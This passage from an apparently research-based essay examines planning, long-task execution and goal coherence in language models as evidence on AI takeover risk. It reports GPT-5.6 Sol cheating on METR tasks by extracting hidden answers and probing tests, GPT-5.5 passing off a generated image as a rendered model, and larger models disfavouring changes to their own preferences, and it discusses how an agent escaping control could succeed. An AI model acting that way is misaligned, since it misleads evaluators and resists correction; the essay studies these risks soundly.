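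With random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems, a drop of about 6%, while GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer. In its written reasoning, Gemini often still identified a domain from its structure, such as Sokoban from the rules for pushing things around a grid. It did this in four domains and never in the other four. Its score fell by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the domains it identified and from 141 to 134 in the others. If it had relied mainly on remembering familiar domains, it should have lost many more problems in the ones it didn't identify.

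Kambhampati's more recent criticism gives a reason for caution about that comparison. He and his co-authors argue in *Position* (2025) that people should stop treating the text a reasoning model writes before its answer as a record of its thinking. Another paper from his group, *Beyond Semantics: The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Reasonless Intermediate Tokens* (2025), tests this idea by training networks to solve mazes using step-by-step records from a search program. Because the records follow exact rules, the researchers could check whether the networks' own intermediate steps were valid.

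Both papers predate Gemini 3.1 Pro, so neither disputes its scores. But if Kambhampati is right, a model could draw on its knowledge of a domain without mentioning it, and readers couldn't rule that out from its written reasoning. The plans are less open to this criticism, because they work regardless of how the model arrived at them. His view would also be a problem for safety, since people couldn't rely on a system's written reasoning to find out what it was planning.

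### Cost and outside help

Language models need far more computing power than classical planners for the same job. The classical planners ran on a single processor core and usually took seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. A company that schedules deliveries would usually be better off with a classical planner. This matters less for the risk argument, because an agent could use a classical planner as a tool.

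La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues built a system of this kind (*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, 2025) and have since tested it with newer models. A language model translates a problem from English into a formal description, passes it to a classical planner, and corrects the description if an error comes back. On its own, GPT-5.4 solved 33% of disguised blocks problems and 7% of disguised delivery problems. With the planner, it solved all of them. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of each set with or without the planner.

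GPT-5.4's low scores are strange, because the smaller GPT-5 mini averaged 77% on four sets of problems where GPT-5.4 averaged 28%. The way the researchers ran or graded the models may explain part of the gap, since they used another language model as the judge. The combined system's success still shows why a language model's failure to plan by itself wouldn't prove that AI systems can't plan. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in the LLM Era*, argue that the field is moving towards using language models to write planning programs, which people can verify and then run with little computation.

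### Realistic tasks

Models do less well when a problem comes in ordinary language with many requirements. In *PlanningBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested them on 467 tasks based on practical work, such as drawing up hiring plans, grouping students and deciding which power stations should run. Each task came with a checklist of requirements. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, met 92% of them on average but produced a fully correct plan for only 63% of the tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro met 88% and got 53% of the plans fully right. In many of these tasks, one mistake can make the whole plan useless, just as a hospital can't use a staff roster that leaves Sunday night uncovered.

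About two-thirds of GPT-5.4's failures were wrong calculations or assignments, such as scheduling one person for two jobs at the same time. In another 15% it left out a requirement, and in 11% it lost track of how the plan had changed. It was fully correct on 63% of tasks with two to six checklist items but only 40% of those with 15 or more.

These scores probably understate what the models could do in practice. The task generator made tasks harder whenever a weaker model solved one, and the models could not use tools, although a scheduling program would catch many of the errors. A language model also graded the answers, so some marks may be wrong. Zhao and colleagues found that training could reduce such failures. A smaller model trained on 300 of their tasks increased its share of fully correct plans on TravelPlanner, a separate test, from 29% to 47%.

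Other researchers test the skills that go into planning separately. In *ACPBench Hard*, Kokel et al. (2026) asked models questions such as which actions are possible in a given situation and what one of them would lead to. With a few exceptions, the models scored below 65%, and Kokel et al. conclude that they lack even the basic ability to identify possible actions. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with valid plans of several hundred steps. The models they tested may have been older, or listing every possible action may be harder than finding one that helps. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) reports evidence from the same test that planning involves two distinct abilities. If so, a score for one would be a poor guide to the other. As recently as February 2026, *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) described the planning abilities of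 language models as "contested".

### From formal problems to strategy

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long, which makes some domains much easier. Gemini often solved blocks problems by putting every block on the table and building the towers from scratch, which always works but can waste many moves. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, and classical planners still have a clear advantage there. That advantage matters less for the risk argument than it would for a factory, because a plan to gain power can work without being the shortest. But a longer plan would give people more chances to notice it.

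A more serious limitation is that nothing unexpected happens in classical planning. If actions can fail, a fixed list of steps isn't enough. The planner needs a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for each situation that might arise. If information is incomplete, the planner also has to work out which situation it is in, and may have to act just to find out. PlanBench included a mild version of this problem, in which someone moved a block partway through a plan and the model received a report of the change. GPT-4 found a valid new plan 48% of the time. The comparison with classical planners included no surprises, and none of these tests had an opponent who changed the situation on purpose, as a security team would.

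A formal problem also comes with a complete and correct list of actions and their effects. A system trying to obtain computing power without permission would have to discover for itself what it could do and what would follow. Kambhampati's group thought language models were better at this than at putting known actions in order, and the best models are now good at that too. But these tests don't show whether a model can do both together over a long strategy. The break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence that models can, at least on computers, because the agents had to find their own way in. But a computer returns the result of each command almost immediately, and hundreds of agents were involved, so trial and error may have replaced much of the planning they would otherwise have needed.

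In all these tests, a person also supplied the goal, so a high score is evidence that a model could plan how to reach a goal, but not that it would pursue one of its own.

Someone who lowered their probability for Carlsmith's first premise because language models couldn't put actions in a workable order should now reverse most of that reduction. The best models can order actions correctly for a wide range of formal problems, and others can use a classical planner. It is still reasonable to doubt that they can plan strategically, but now mainly because they may not be able to predict the effects of their actions. Even a perfect planner will produce a plan that fails if it is given a wrong description of the world, and nobody has a reliable description of how governments, companies and security teams would respond to an AI system that tried to take control.

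## Can they carry a long task through to the end?

A system with a good plan can still make a mistake while carrying it out, which researchers call a failure of execution. In slides for a debate at New York University in March 2023, LeCun gave a mathematical reason to expect language models to fail in this way on long tasks. He headed one slide "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model produces one token at a time and adds each one to the input for the next, so an early mistake remains in its input. LeCun argued that if every token carries some risk of a mistake, the chance of a fully correct answer shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer.

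### How errors compound

Suppose a task has *t* steps, a system gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of finishing it is then

*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*ᵗ.

A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes ten steps without error in 90% of its attempts, 100 steps in 37% and 1,000 steps in about 0.004%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to work out the longest task that a system can finish at a chosen success rate *s*. If that length is *H*, then *p*ᴴ = *s*. Taking logarithms of both sides gives *H* × ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), so

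*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

LeCun's argument is about how success falls along one row of this table as tasks get longer, while optimists look down the columns to see the effect of greater accuracy per step. When *p* is close to 1, the 50% length is roughly 0.69 / (1 − *p*), so halving the error rate doubles the length of task a system can finish. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks minor on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. Developers could therefore double the length every seven months by halving the error rate at the same pace, even though each gain in accuracy per step would be smaller than the last.

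The formula can't settle the dispute. LeCun is right that any constant error rate limits how long a task a system can complete, but the rate need not stay constant. The optimists' case depends on the rate continuing to fall, and some mistakes may have causes that further training doesn't remove.

Both sides also assume that accuracy is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that the system never corrects a mistake. The last assumption is the least realistic, because reasoning models often go back to fix a wrong step and agents can learn from error messages. If a system repaired nine out of ten of its mistakes, 99% accuracy per step would in effect be 99.9%, and the system could complete about 690 steps instead of 69. But if one mistake made the next more likely, even LeCun's formula would overestimate the system's chance of success.

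### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested these assumptions with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge, so a model can fail only in execution. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the researchers give the model one word, and it has to look up the number, add it to a running total and report the result. An ordinary computer program would do this without error.

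They gave the task to seven models with between 4 and 32 billion weights and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce that result, so accuracy must have fallen after the near-perfect first turn. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, although the task only required looking up and adding numbers.

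Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. This might have been because the input was getting longer or because it contained the model's own mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a record in which they controlled the share of wrong ones, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free record, models with more than 200 billion weights were still almost perfect. The more errors the record contained, the worse models did, and making them larger didn't solve the problem. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way may continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

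For these models, then, the error rate was not constant and the errors were not independent, so the formula overestimated how long they would last. But the effect disappeared in reasoning models. Versions of Qwen3 that reasoned before each answer were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were right or wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the correct answer instead of the most likely continuation. The software also deleted their reasoning from previous turns, so they may have treated each turn as a new problem. Asking models to check their earlier totals worked less well. It helped some models at first, but the checks filled the available input space, and the reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

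The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could add up correctly within one turn at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version, managed more than 100. The totals were 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. If the error rate were the same at every step, these results would imply an accuracy per step of about 99.8% for Gemini and 99.99% for GPT-5. A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points would allow GPT-5 to complete a task 18 times as long.

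Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that doing well on a task like this is necessary for handling long real tasks, but not sufficient. A real agent chooses among many possible actions and can often undo a bad one, which this task didn't allow. They also reviewed other researchers' notes on failed attempts at three more realistic tests, and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. These estimates are rough because whether a step in such a task was a mistake is often a matter of opinion. They think the Tower of Hanoi failures in *The Illusion of Thinking* were failures of execution.

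### Measuring tasks in human time

Counting steps is hard outside artificial tasks, because it's unclear how many steps a task like fixing a bug involves. METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, instead measures tasks by how long they take people. It introduced this approach in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. This is not the length of time a model can work by itself, since AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

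METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which has four main steps.

1. METR assembles a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically. The current set has 228 tasks, which take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours.
2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable times, it uses estimates.
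3. It runs each AI model several times on each task.
4. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.

The curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives exactly 50%.

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
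|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 11 hours, if cheating counts as failure |

The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from January, when METR (2026) re-estimated its results with more tasks. In March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to about a quarter, so the values for 2025 are probably somewhat too high. Since 2019, the horizon has doubled about every seven months. In the January data, it doubled every 89 days from 2024 onwards.

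METR's original paper attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. This suggests that the error rate in LeCun's argument has been falling and that his assumption of no correction has become less accurate. Models have also improved at working without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's 50% horizon without such reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes, on a different set of tasks. The same project had predicted, using data up to April 2026, that such horizons might exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

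A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do half of what an employee does in 12 hours. The people METR times are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, and someone who already knew the project would often be much faster. The instructions are also unusually clear, and METR found that agents do worse when tasks are messier. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR extended the method to other areas, such as self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface, and found similar exponential growth, but the horizons differed greatly.

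### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail often, but only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR timed people on just five of those 31, and no task exceeds 30 hours. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described the task set as "nearly saturated".

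With so few long tasks, a handful of results can change a model's horizon by hours. In March, METR (2026) re-estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon without the tasks it had made public, and the estimate fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on those tasks.

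The task lengths are uncertain too. METR calculates that about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at eight hours might take two. The tasks listed as longest are more likely to be overestimates, partly because overestimating a task's length can put it in that group. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by around 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

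Cheating was another problem when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR detected more of it than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

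| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

The results differ so much because only a few long tasks determine where the curve reaches 50%, and their scores depend on how cheating is counted. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of those tasks. Counting those attempts as successes left too few failures for the curve to fall to 50% within the range METR can measure, so the estimate of more than 270 hours refers to tasks nine times longer than any in the set.

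METR considers none of the three figures robust. The 11-hour figure follows METR's standard method of counting cheating as failure, but it could be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Based on other test results and the long-term trend, METR thought the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, but METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions.

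### Half the time or four times out of five?

Few employers would accept a worker who failed half their tasks, so METR also calculates an 80% horizon. Comparing it with the 50% horizon is one way to test whether errors accumulate at a constant rate.

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that AI agents might have something like the half-life of a radioactive element. In his model, an agent faces the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, with minutes measured in human working time. Its chance of success is then

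P(success) = 2^(−*t* / *h*),

which is the formula for compounding errors with minutes in place of steps. Setting this equal to 0.8 gives *t* = *h* × log₂(1.25) ≈ 0.32*h*. The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon for every model.

METR originally estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete 289-minute tasks half the time, and raised this 50% horizon to 320 minutes after adding more tasks. Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes from the original estimate. METR measured 27 minutes, only 9% of the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 was therefore much less reliable on short tasks than a constant failure rate would imply.

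A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's 50% horizon under the older method. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, only about one task in 32 would have given the same result six times in a row.

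Suppose that half of all tasks had a half-life of one hour for some model and the other half had a half-life of 100 hours. Each kind of task would fit Ord's model perfectly, but together they would give an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours, a ratio of 0.15. The harder tasks pull the success rate below 80% early, while the easier ones keep it near 50% for a long time.

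Some of the gap also comes from how METR fits its curves. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and these failures make the fitted curve too shallow, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change only improved its results. Its 80% horizon rose from about 70 minutes to more than two hours.

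METR's standard curve gives a ratio of about 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.6. Four versions of the curve that also correct for errors in the task lengths give ratios between 0.17 and 0.20. These corrections are very uncertain, but they suggest that the true ratio is closer to Ord's prediction than the published figures are, though still well below it.

Trying again helps an agent more when its failures are bad luck than when some tasks are much harder for it than others. If failures were purely bad luck, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in five attempts 97% of the time. If it always fails on a third of tasks, as GPT-5 did, repeating the same attempt can't raise its success rate above two-thirds.

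Neither horizon measures how long a model can work with very high reliability. For a system with a 12-hour horizon at 50%, Ord's model gives a horizon of about ten minutes at 99%. Extending METR's standard curve for Claude Opus 4.6 gives about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would require many more tasks, including very short ones.

### Freelance projects

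The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on work that is less tidy than METR's tasks. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, it consists of 240 projects from professional freelancers, such as architectural plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. Each comes with the original brief, the client's files and the professional's finished work. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

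When the benchmark came out in 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In October, Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25%, GPT-6 Astra at 20.83% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 17.92%. The gap between the top two is one project.

These scores are hard to reconcile with METR's horizons if both measure the same ability. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, but it completed only 4% of freelance projects with a median length of about 12 hours. Many of the projects require skills that METR's tasks don't test, such as operating design software or judging how an animation looks.

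Compounding errors do not explain the low scores well either. If they were the main obstacle, agents should do worse on projects that took people longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that success stayed about the same or rose slightly as projects got longer. Agents took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a fast-moving video game, which a professional can do quickly. Among the early agents' failures, 46% involved poor-quality work and 36% involved incomplete work, with some projects in both groups. Incomplete work may reflect a failure to carry a task through, but poor-quality work such as an amateurish drawing probably reflects a lack of skill.

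Marcus and Ernest Davis objected to METR's original graph in 2025, arguing that the time a person needs for a task is a poor measure of how hard it is for a machine. The freelance results support their objection for remote work in general. But in software, AI does fail more often at tasks that take people longer, so METR's trend is still informative about the field where AI agents are most likely to cause harm by themselves.

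The automation rate rose partly because the agents were tested under better conditions. The first tests allowed $30 of computing per project. The July tests allowed $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, along with professional software and up to 24 hours. A second agent also criticised the work and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety found this especially useful because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. The benefit of a second agent is evidence against the assumption that errors go uncorrected, but it also shows that the agents were poor at correcting themselves.

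Human judges are still necessary too. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an automated judge to match human verdicts on older models, but that judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. In one project, instead of rendering its crude 3D model of a bathroom, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of one, and the fault was obvious only to someone who opened the 3D model.

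Even a perfect score on the index wouldn't mean that AI could replace freelancers. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. The index leaves out work that involves talking to clients, who in practice change their minds and explain poorly what they want. Agents score higher on some other tests of professional work. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 public tasks with verifiable outcomes, the highest listed pass rate is 45.9%, by Gemini 4 Carbon.

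### Research with help from people

AI companies use agents for long tasks in their own research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. A success rate that includes these tasks measures what agents and researchers achieve together. It's unclear how much the researchers helped, since they might have rescued a failing experiment or just answered a question.

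In a September 2026 essay asking where the "intelligence explosion" is, the technology writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Over the same months, models' scores on many public tests rose sharply. If he is right, those gains have not yet made agents much better at the work that would speed up AI development. But the success rate could also stay flat if researchers gave agents harder tasks as the agents improved. Telling these explanations apart would require results on a fixed set of research tasks, with and without help.

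### How reliable would a dangerous agent have to be?

Execution matters most for Carlsmith's fifth premise, the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Suppose disempowering humanity took ten stages, and an agent had an 80% chance of completing each. It would complete all ten about 11% of the time. With a 50% chance at each stage, it would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. A critic can therefore fairly object to arguments that treat a system as dangerous because it can complete each stage some of the time.

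But a low success rate offers much less protection if the agent can keep trying. With a one-in-1,000 chance of success each time, a thousand independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts by copies of the same model are not independent, though, because the copies tend to fail at the same things, and people would respond to the failures they noticed. Unreliability therefore protects people most when mistakes are visible and hard to undo, as in an attempt to bribe an official, and less when an agent can practise unobserved, for example by testing an attack on its own copy of a program.

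An agent can also choose a route that avoids the tasks it is bad at, whereas a freelancer's client decides what the project requires. But an agent working against people's wishes would lose the human help that often lets today's agents finish long tasks. OpenAI's researchers step in because they want the experiment to succeed. An agent trying to escape their control would have to notice and repair its own mistakes, or find people willing to help it.

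## Do they pursue goals consistently?

An agent can finish a long task without having any aim that outlasts it. A user who asks a coding agent to fix a bug supplies the objective, the agent stops when the tests pass, and the next user may give the same model a different task. A takeover would require a system to keep one aim through months of other work, put it ahead of its instructions and act on it when an opportunity came. If many copies of a model took part, they would also have to pursue roughly the same goal. Instrumental convergence, the claim that power helps with almost any goal, matters much less for a system whose goals end with its current task, since power takes time to become useful.

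### How goal-directed will useful systems be?

The risk argument works best for a utility maximizer, which gives every outcome a number and always does whatever it expects to lead to the highest one. Grace points out that no physical system could do the necessary calculations, so every real agent is at best a "pseudo-agent". She imagines a range of these that begins with a thermostat. A better thermostat might also open the windows, and one near the far end of the range might buy research and build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. Her "weak pseudo-agents" are near the simple thermostat. A robot with a huge number of "if X, then Y" reflexes might tidy a house reliably without ever looking for a strange new way to do it.

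The usual reply is that customers will pay for more agency, because they want a system that can work out how to solve a problem without a person breaking it down first. Grace partly agrees. But she argues that if strong maximizers do harm whenever their objective is slightly wrong, customers will experience some of that harm on a small scale and choose less agentic systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She admits that some of the harm will fall on other people, so the market will favour more agency than is good for society. In 2022 she also thought it possible that most demand would be for systems like image generators, which turn an input into an output. Developers have since competed to build agents with ever longer time horizons, so demand has moved closer to strong maximizers than that scenario allowed,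 though it may still be far from them.

A more theoretical reply uses coherence arguments, which hold that an agent with inconsistent preferences loses out by its own standards and so has a reason to become consistent. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples. If it has a pear, a trader can offer it a banana for the pear and a penny, then an apple for the banana and a penny, then the pear for the apple and a penny. The agent ends up with its original pear and three fewer pennies.

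Grace doubts that repairing inconsistent preferences would reliably make them consistent. Her example is an agent that ranks apples above bananas, bananas level with oranges, oranges above pears, and pears above apples. It notices a conflict over oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 on different grounds that a robot that only twitches is perfectly consistent if its utility function values twitching. Consistency alone therefore doesn't give a system goals about the outside world. These arguments leave open the empirical questions of how much pressure towards coherence a real system would face and how fast it would change.

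### The hot mess hypothesis

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), then a researcher at Google, suspected that agents generally become less coherent as they become more intelligent, an idea he called the hot mess theory. People are the most intelligent animals, and they constantly change their goals and sabotage themselves. When language models misbehave, he wrote, they do something poorly thought out that changes with the wording of the prompt, and they are almost never pursuing some other clear goal.

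He tested it by surveying scientists he knew, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities, made up of AI models, animals and other organisms, well-known people, and organizations. Five people then ranked the whole list by intelligence, and another six ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed goal would explain each entity's behaviour. Nobody knew the hypothesis, and nobody ranked both qualities. Within each category, the raters judged the more intelligent entities to be less coherent.

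Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment and gave reasons to doubt it. The raters agreed well about intelligence but poorly about coherence. They may also have mistaken purposes they didn't understand for a lack of purpose. A crow, for example, might be as coherent as a sea anemone but harder to understand. And an agent's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If the total grew tenfold while the share fell by half, the agent would still be five times as effective.

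That last point most weakens any reassurance the theory might offer. A LessWrong commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* said the reassuring argument requires that an agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also the more coherent of the two, and called the argument "obviously wrong". People have wiped out many species whose behaviour is simpler and more consistent than their own. Jakub, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, suggested looking instead at how much influence a system has on its surroundings. These replies show that an incoherent system can do great harm, but the usual risk argument also says that the harm would come from a system carrying out a plan.

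### Bias and variance

Three years later Sohl-Dickstein helped to replace the survey with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from a research programme run by Anthropic, ran models many times on the same task and divided their errors into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the average result lies from the target, and variance is how widely the individual results scatter around their own average. The researchers' main measure is

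error-incoherence = Variance / Error,

which runs from 0, when a model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes cancel out on average. Suppose a shop wants an agent to order 20 crates of drinks a week.

| Weekly order | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 23 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 17 or 23, equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 21 or 25, equally often | 9 | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |
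| 19 or 21, equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent that always orders 23 crates behaves as if it wanted 23, as a system with the wrong goal would. The agent that alternates between 17 and 23 makes equally large errors but has no consistent wrong target.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software bugs from the SWE-bench benchmark, and questions about how a model would act in situations relevant to AI risk. For the bugs, they recorded which of a program's tests each attempt passed and compared this with passing every test. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that applies to probabilities.

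Their most robust finding is that the longer models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so to check whether difficulty explained the result, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but the longer attempts were considerably more incoherent. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked one question about disconnection.

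Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions and slightly less coherent errors on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they improved faster at identifying the target than at moving towards it consistently.

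Allowing models more reasoning reduced variance a little. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to the same question reduced it in proportion to the number of answers. An agent usually can't average its actions this way, because it can't reset the world after each attempt, but it could average its judgements before acting.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. In a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

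### Objections to the inference

The forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the measurements don't support that conclusion. Error-incoherence is the share of a system's error that is random, so it can be high in a system that almost never fails. The agent that orders 19 or 21 crates is as incoherent as the one that orders 17 or 23, but it is much better at its job. A superhuman system would score as highly incoherent if its few remaining errors were random, while a rock would score as perfectly coherent because its behavior never varies.

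The post also disputes the findings on model size. In another model family, Gemma 3, larger models made more coherent errors on four of five groups of questions and slightly less coherent errors on the hardest group. The small networks that imitated an optimizer missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they had a different goal. The paper also argues that nobody should expect AI to become an optimizer without great effort, because optimizers make up a vanishingly small part of all possible dynamical systems. But training routinely produces systems that write grammatical English, and those also make up a vanishingly small part.

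In a reply, the paper's team conceded that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply, especially for superintelligence. They had measured what is more precisely called "cross-sample error-consistency", and had not studied whether a model's errors agree within a single run. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence", and its summary now describes the relationship between error-incoherence and intelligence as inconsistent.

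The distinction in that reply matters for the risk argument because Carlsmith's conditions require a system to keep to one plan for as long as the plan takes. A model could settle on a different aim in each of 30 runs and still pursue each aim steadily until the run ends. The measurements are evidence against a plot that needs many separate runs to pursue the same aim, but they provide little evidence about what a single long run could do.

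Most of the tasks also had a right answer, so even the bias measured on them is rarely evidence about goals. A model that picks the same wrong answer every time it attempts a chemistry question probably has a fixed misconception. And a system that hid its real aim during testing would answer correctly, so the aim wouldn't show up in its measured bias. The paper's conclusion about accidents therefore goes well beyond its data. Its finding about length is still useful, because it came from several kinds of task and didn't depend on difficulty alone.

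The researchers still see wrong goals as a possible problem. They divide bias into how far a model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what people intended. More capable models should have less of the first kind, but ability alone won't correct the second. If training rewards the wrong thing, a better model will pursue it more accurately.

### Do models have stable preferences?

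A year before the Hot Mess paper, a group led by the Center for AI Safety had reported almost the opposite trend. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The model had to say which it preferred. The researchers then fitted a utility to each outcome using the formula

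P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ measures how much that utility varies, and Φ is the standard bell-curve function that turns the gap into a probability. The better the formula fits a model's choices, the more those choices resemble the choices of an agent with one consistent ranking.

The fit improved as models became larger. The largest models had circular preferences, as in the fruit example, in fewer than 1% of the sampled groups of three outcomes, whereas random choices would produce them in 25%. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average value of the possible results. In open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models picked the option to which they assigned the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models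 as they grow. For instance, they found that larger models more strongly disfavoured futures in which their own preferences had changed, but also disfavoured gaining power by coercion.

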